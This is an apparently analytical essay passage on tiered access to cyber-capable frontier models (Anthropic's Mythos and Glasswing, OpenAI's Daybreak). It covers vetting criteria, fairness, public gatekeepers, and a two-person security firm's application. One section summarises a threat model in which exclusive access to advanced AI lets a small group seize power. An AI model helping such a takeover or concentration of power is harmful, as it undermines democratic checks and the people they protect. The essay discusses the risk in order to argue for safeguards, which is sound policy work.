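It is less clear whether the directive demeaned foreigners than whether it was badly aimed. Export controls have a long history and need not express contempt for anyone. On Hellman's view, the answer would depend on the context. The directive would look worse if officials treated foreign staff as suspects after colleagues with the same jobs and vetting had kept their access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they can check users' nationality. A company that can do this would not have to switch a model off for everyone next time, so the next directive could cut off only foreigners.

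### The complaint of middle powers

In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Hurel argues that the episode showed allied countries that they could lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wished. This complaint still holds now that the controls have been lifted, because a country whose banks and hospitals depend on an American model is like a town whose neighbour owns the only device. On Pettit's account, the town remains in the neighbour's power even if the neighbour is friendly. The US government's actions affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. According to DW, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

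Hurel describes several ways countries are trying to become less dependent. A group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, plans to develop a British frontier model. Latin America has Latam-GPT, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open Chinese models. Rich countries can try to build their own frontier models, but this is expensive and the results may not match Mythos. More countries can use open models, but these lag the frontier by some months. Many countries can do neither, so if Britain and France become independent, poorer countries may have even fewer allies in asking for better rules.

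Hurel would prefer shared, published standards for deciding who gets access. The middle powers object that others can cut them off without giving reasons, so this proposal fits their complaint better than a demand that every country have its own Mythos. A government could still legitimately suspend a dangerous model in an emergency, but it would have to explain the danger to the countries affected and restore access on terms they knew in advance.

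### Deciding without being arbitrary

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI sets itself the goal of avoiding "arbitrarily deciding who gets access" for legitimate use. It proposes to rely on clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. It also says that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves would be neither practical nor appropriate.

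A decision can be arbitrary because it follows no rule, or because it follows a rule unrelated to its purpose, such as admitting only applicants whose names begin with A. OpenAI does well on the second point because its requirements for identity, secure logins and authorised work all bear on whether someone is likely to misuse the model or lose control of it.

It does less well on the first. OpenAI checks identity by a fairly objective method, but passing the check doesn't guarantee admission. The company also weighs risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Two honest reviewers could easily disagree about the last of these. It also seems to favour companies whose discoveries help many others over a clinic that only wants to protect itself, and applicants can't know how much it counts.

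Some applicants have found the results baffling. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports passing the identity check and then receiving a message that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Support staff apparently said they could not find out what was wrong or pass the case on. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another user reports losing Daybreak Blue without explanation a day after getting it. Support referred that case to a specialist.

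These are two people's accounts, so they don't show how common such cases are, and software faults might explain both. But a fault is still arbitrary to the applicant, and automation makes it more important to have a person who can investigate. A clear rule also does little to help applicants who can't find out which part of it they failed.

Anthropic publishes more detail, so a small testing firm can read exactly what evidence to send for Red Team Access. Anthropic warns that having all of it does not guarantee approval, which is reasonable because a criminal could read the list too. The process would be fairer still if Anthropic told rejected applicants what evidence was missing, at least where this wouldn't help an impostor.

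### Protecting people outside the programme

Developers have a good reply to the people they leave out. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the Glasswing programme gave defenders time to fix flaws before criminals got models of similar ability. People outside the programme have less access, but they benefit from the inequality if the fixes reach them.

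How much people outside the programme gain depends on how much of their software the partners maintain, how many flaws the partners fix, and how many fixes users install in time. Suppose that 60% of a hospital's exploitable flaws are in software that the partners maintain, that the partners fix half of those in time, and that the hospital installs half of the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. The programme then removes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%, of the hospital's flaws. Raising either the partners' fix rate or the hospital's installation rate to 90% would increase that to 27%. A developer that wants to protect people outside its programme should therefore care about how updates reach small organisations as well as how many flaws its partners find.

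Even if the partners did their work perfectly, the other 40% would remain, which could include badly configured servers and equipment that vendors no longer support. A programme for software vendors would not fix a hospital's shared password, and Hurel also worries that attention to frontier models distracts from basic measures such as secure logins and resistance to phishing.

How long the head start lasts also matters. In June 2026, Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

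In August, Anthropic partly separated the benefits of a model from access to it. Some customers can now have Mythos scan code they own, and security companies are building it into their products. The user receives a patch or an alert but can't instruct the model directly, so it is much harder to make it write an attack. A hospital that gets good patches this way has little reason to envy a Glasswing partner. But for now only customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can get the scans, and the hospital still needs someone to review the patches.

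Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. The credits pay for the use of Claude, so they don't directly give tired volunteers more time, although automation may save them some.

The reply is therefore sound within its limits, but it is a prediction. Outsiders could check it if developers published how many of the flaws had been fixed in updates released to users, and how many hospitals or councils had installed those updates. A count of discoveries doesn't show whether the programme is protecting people outside it.

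### Power at the gate

Users of a tiered model depend on whoever controls access to it. Under Anthropic's rules, the company may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Refused applicants can reapply to Anthropic, but the published rules include no appeal to anyone else. A security team could lose its main tool during an investigation because a reviewer misunderstood the team's work.

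Anthropic needs to be able to act quickly, because it would be absurd to wait for a hearing while someone is using Mythos to break into a bank. That supports letting the company suspend the account at once and having an independent reviewer look at the case afterwards, but not making the company the final judge of its own mistakes. On Kolodny's account, this review would matter even if it rarely changed the result.

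Government involvement can provide a check on the company, but it can also add a second gatekeeper. Anthropic decides on Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, which may know things about threats to power grids that the company does not. A foreign grid operator could reasonably wonder whose interests the reviewers had in mind. Hurel discusses a US executive order from June 2026 that invites developers to let the government examine certain models before anyone else. Officials use a classified threshold to decide which models the order covers. She contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which lets the EU's AI Office demand access on a legal basis that anyone can read.

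Hurel asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it. Anthropic and OpenAI state who sets the tiers and publish some of the criteria, but their published rules include little about what people can do if they are denied access.

A far larger danger would arise if the gatekeepers kept the best capabilities for themselves. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could allow a small group to seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the plotters would no longer need their cooperation. Exclusive access makes this worse, because a group whose systems were much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or developing weapons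 would face no comparable opposition.

Nothing about Glasswing amounts to this. Mythos can't replace an army, and sharing it with 200 organisations leaves Anthropic with less exclusive power than if it had kept the model to itself. The argument also concerns AI systems more capable than today's, so it is more speculative than the concerns about ransomware. But the tiers do not address this risk. They restrict customers, for example by limiting outside teams to 25 users, but not the chief executive or others working for the developer or the government, who are best placed to misuse a model for such a purpose.

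*Model access for third-parties*, a post on an online forum, uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between what a company's employees can use and what outsiders can. It argues that safety researchers and auditors should have the same access as employees. This would add perhaps only a few hundred users, but someone independent would then know what the best systems could do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise favour sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups, which is much more limited than publishing the weights. If a company and a government restrict a model together and in secret, they remove one of the main checks on each, even if they protect the model carefully from hackers.

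### Putting public bodies in charge

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, suggest that bodies such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, should decide who may use which AI systems. Tier 1, for learning, would contain weak systems that anyone could download. Tier 2, for research and development, would require more identification and monitoring as the systems became more capable. Tier 3 would contain frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use and nobody could download.

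The body would rate each system on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and record of safety (S). Each rating gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the system's overall tier is the highest of them:

T = max{T(C), T(A), T(D), T(S)}.

A weak model with no autonomy, built to control the pumps at a waterworks, might score 1, 1, 3 and 3, which puts it in Tier 3. Taking the maximum score prevents a developer from offsetting a dangerous feature with several harmless ones, but it also means that a village waterworks would face frontier-level vetting to use a very simple model.

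The formula has a greater drawback for the most capable systems. Toh and Jain put systems at or near the frontier in Tier 3 regardless of their purpose. Read literally, this would take Fable away from ordinary customers, although its safeguards already block much of the dangerous work. The present arrangement seems better because the public and the vetted teams use one model with different safeguards, so ordinary customers lose the risky uses but keep the rest.

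The proposal's main advantage is that a public body can have duties a company lacks, such as giving reasons and treating like cases alike. Toh and Jain compare the body's international counterpart to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards that computers use to communicate. The counterpart would publish the criteria for each tier and the evidence required. They do not describe how a refused user could appeal, so the proposal would also need an appeals process. They admit that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that a broad second tier and access for vetted researchers would limit this concentration without eliminating it. A public gatekeeper would not dispel Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's worry about a small group seizing power, because a government can also be that group. It would help if the body that assigned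 the tiers had no privileged access to the systems itself.

### A two-person firm applies

Suppose two people run a security firm that protects 12 rural hospitals in the United States. They registered the business three years ago, both hold a recognised certificate in offensive testing, and their website describes their services. They want to use an AI model to test the hospitals' defences and investigate attacks. Glasswing is not open to them because the 12 hospitals together serve only a few hundred thousand people.

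Under Anthropic's rules, the investigations fit Defense Access, while the break-in tests require Red Team Access. A separate list covers small testing firms that lack accreditation or public credit for reporting a flaw.

| What Anthropic asks for | How the firm fares |
|---|---|
| Business registration at least one year old | Passes |
| Public information about its testing services | Passes |
| At least two testers with offensive security certificates | Passes, with nobody to spare |
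| A redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months | Passes, if a hospital agrees |
| An enterprise or API account | Has to open one |
| Phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, network limits and background checks | Has to arrange any it lacks |
| Separate approval for work on behalf of customers | Has to apply once it has a tier |

The firm could qualify, which counts in the scheme's favor. But if one of the two retires, the firm will no longer meet the third requirement and will need other proof, such as public credit in its own name for finding a flaw. A similar firm that opened six months ago would fail the first requirement, however skilled its founders were.

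An approved tier covers only the firm's own systems (see the last row of the table). To work for the hospitals, the firm must register a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and the hospitals receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Each service needs its own approval, so the firm may need one for testing and another for investigations. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on a managed service in about a week, so the firm could be ready to investigate attacks after about nine days. It could be ready to run break-in tests after three weeks or more.

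The firm must also tell the hospitals that Anthropic will normally retain data from the firm's work. Logs from a hospital's computers may contain patients' details, so the hospitals' lawyers might take longer than Anthropic does.

OpenAI's rules lead to a different result. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* limits the programme to internal security work and expressly excludes "externally offered security services", even though OpenAI's overview seems to make a hospital's consent enough by allowing Daybreak users to test systems that they have explicit permission to test. The firm could therefore use Daybreak to protect its own two laptops, but for its work for clients it would have to use the models with standard safeguards or ask about OpenAI's separate partner programme.

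This exclusion applies however trustworthy the two testers are. It has a purpose, because a contractor's account can reach many organisations' networks, and a thief who took over this firm's account could attack 12 hospitals. But a large hospital with its own security team can apply for Daybreak, while a small one that pays outside contractors can't benefit through them in the same way. OpenAI says it wants to help legitimate defenders "large and small", so the testers' firm can fairly object to a rule that disadvantages the small ones. OpenAI could address the objection by approving contractors who show their clients only finished work, as Anthropic does.

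Microsoft's access to Mythos still doesn't by itself entitle the two testers to it. If Anthropic refused them because they couldn't secure their accounts, the refusal would be justified and would make the hospitals safer. They can reasonably ask for an application process that a two-person firm can complete, a reason if they fail, and a review by someone outside Anthropic if the reason seems wrong. They should also apply before any of their clients is attacked, because nine days is a long time for a hospital to be without its records.
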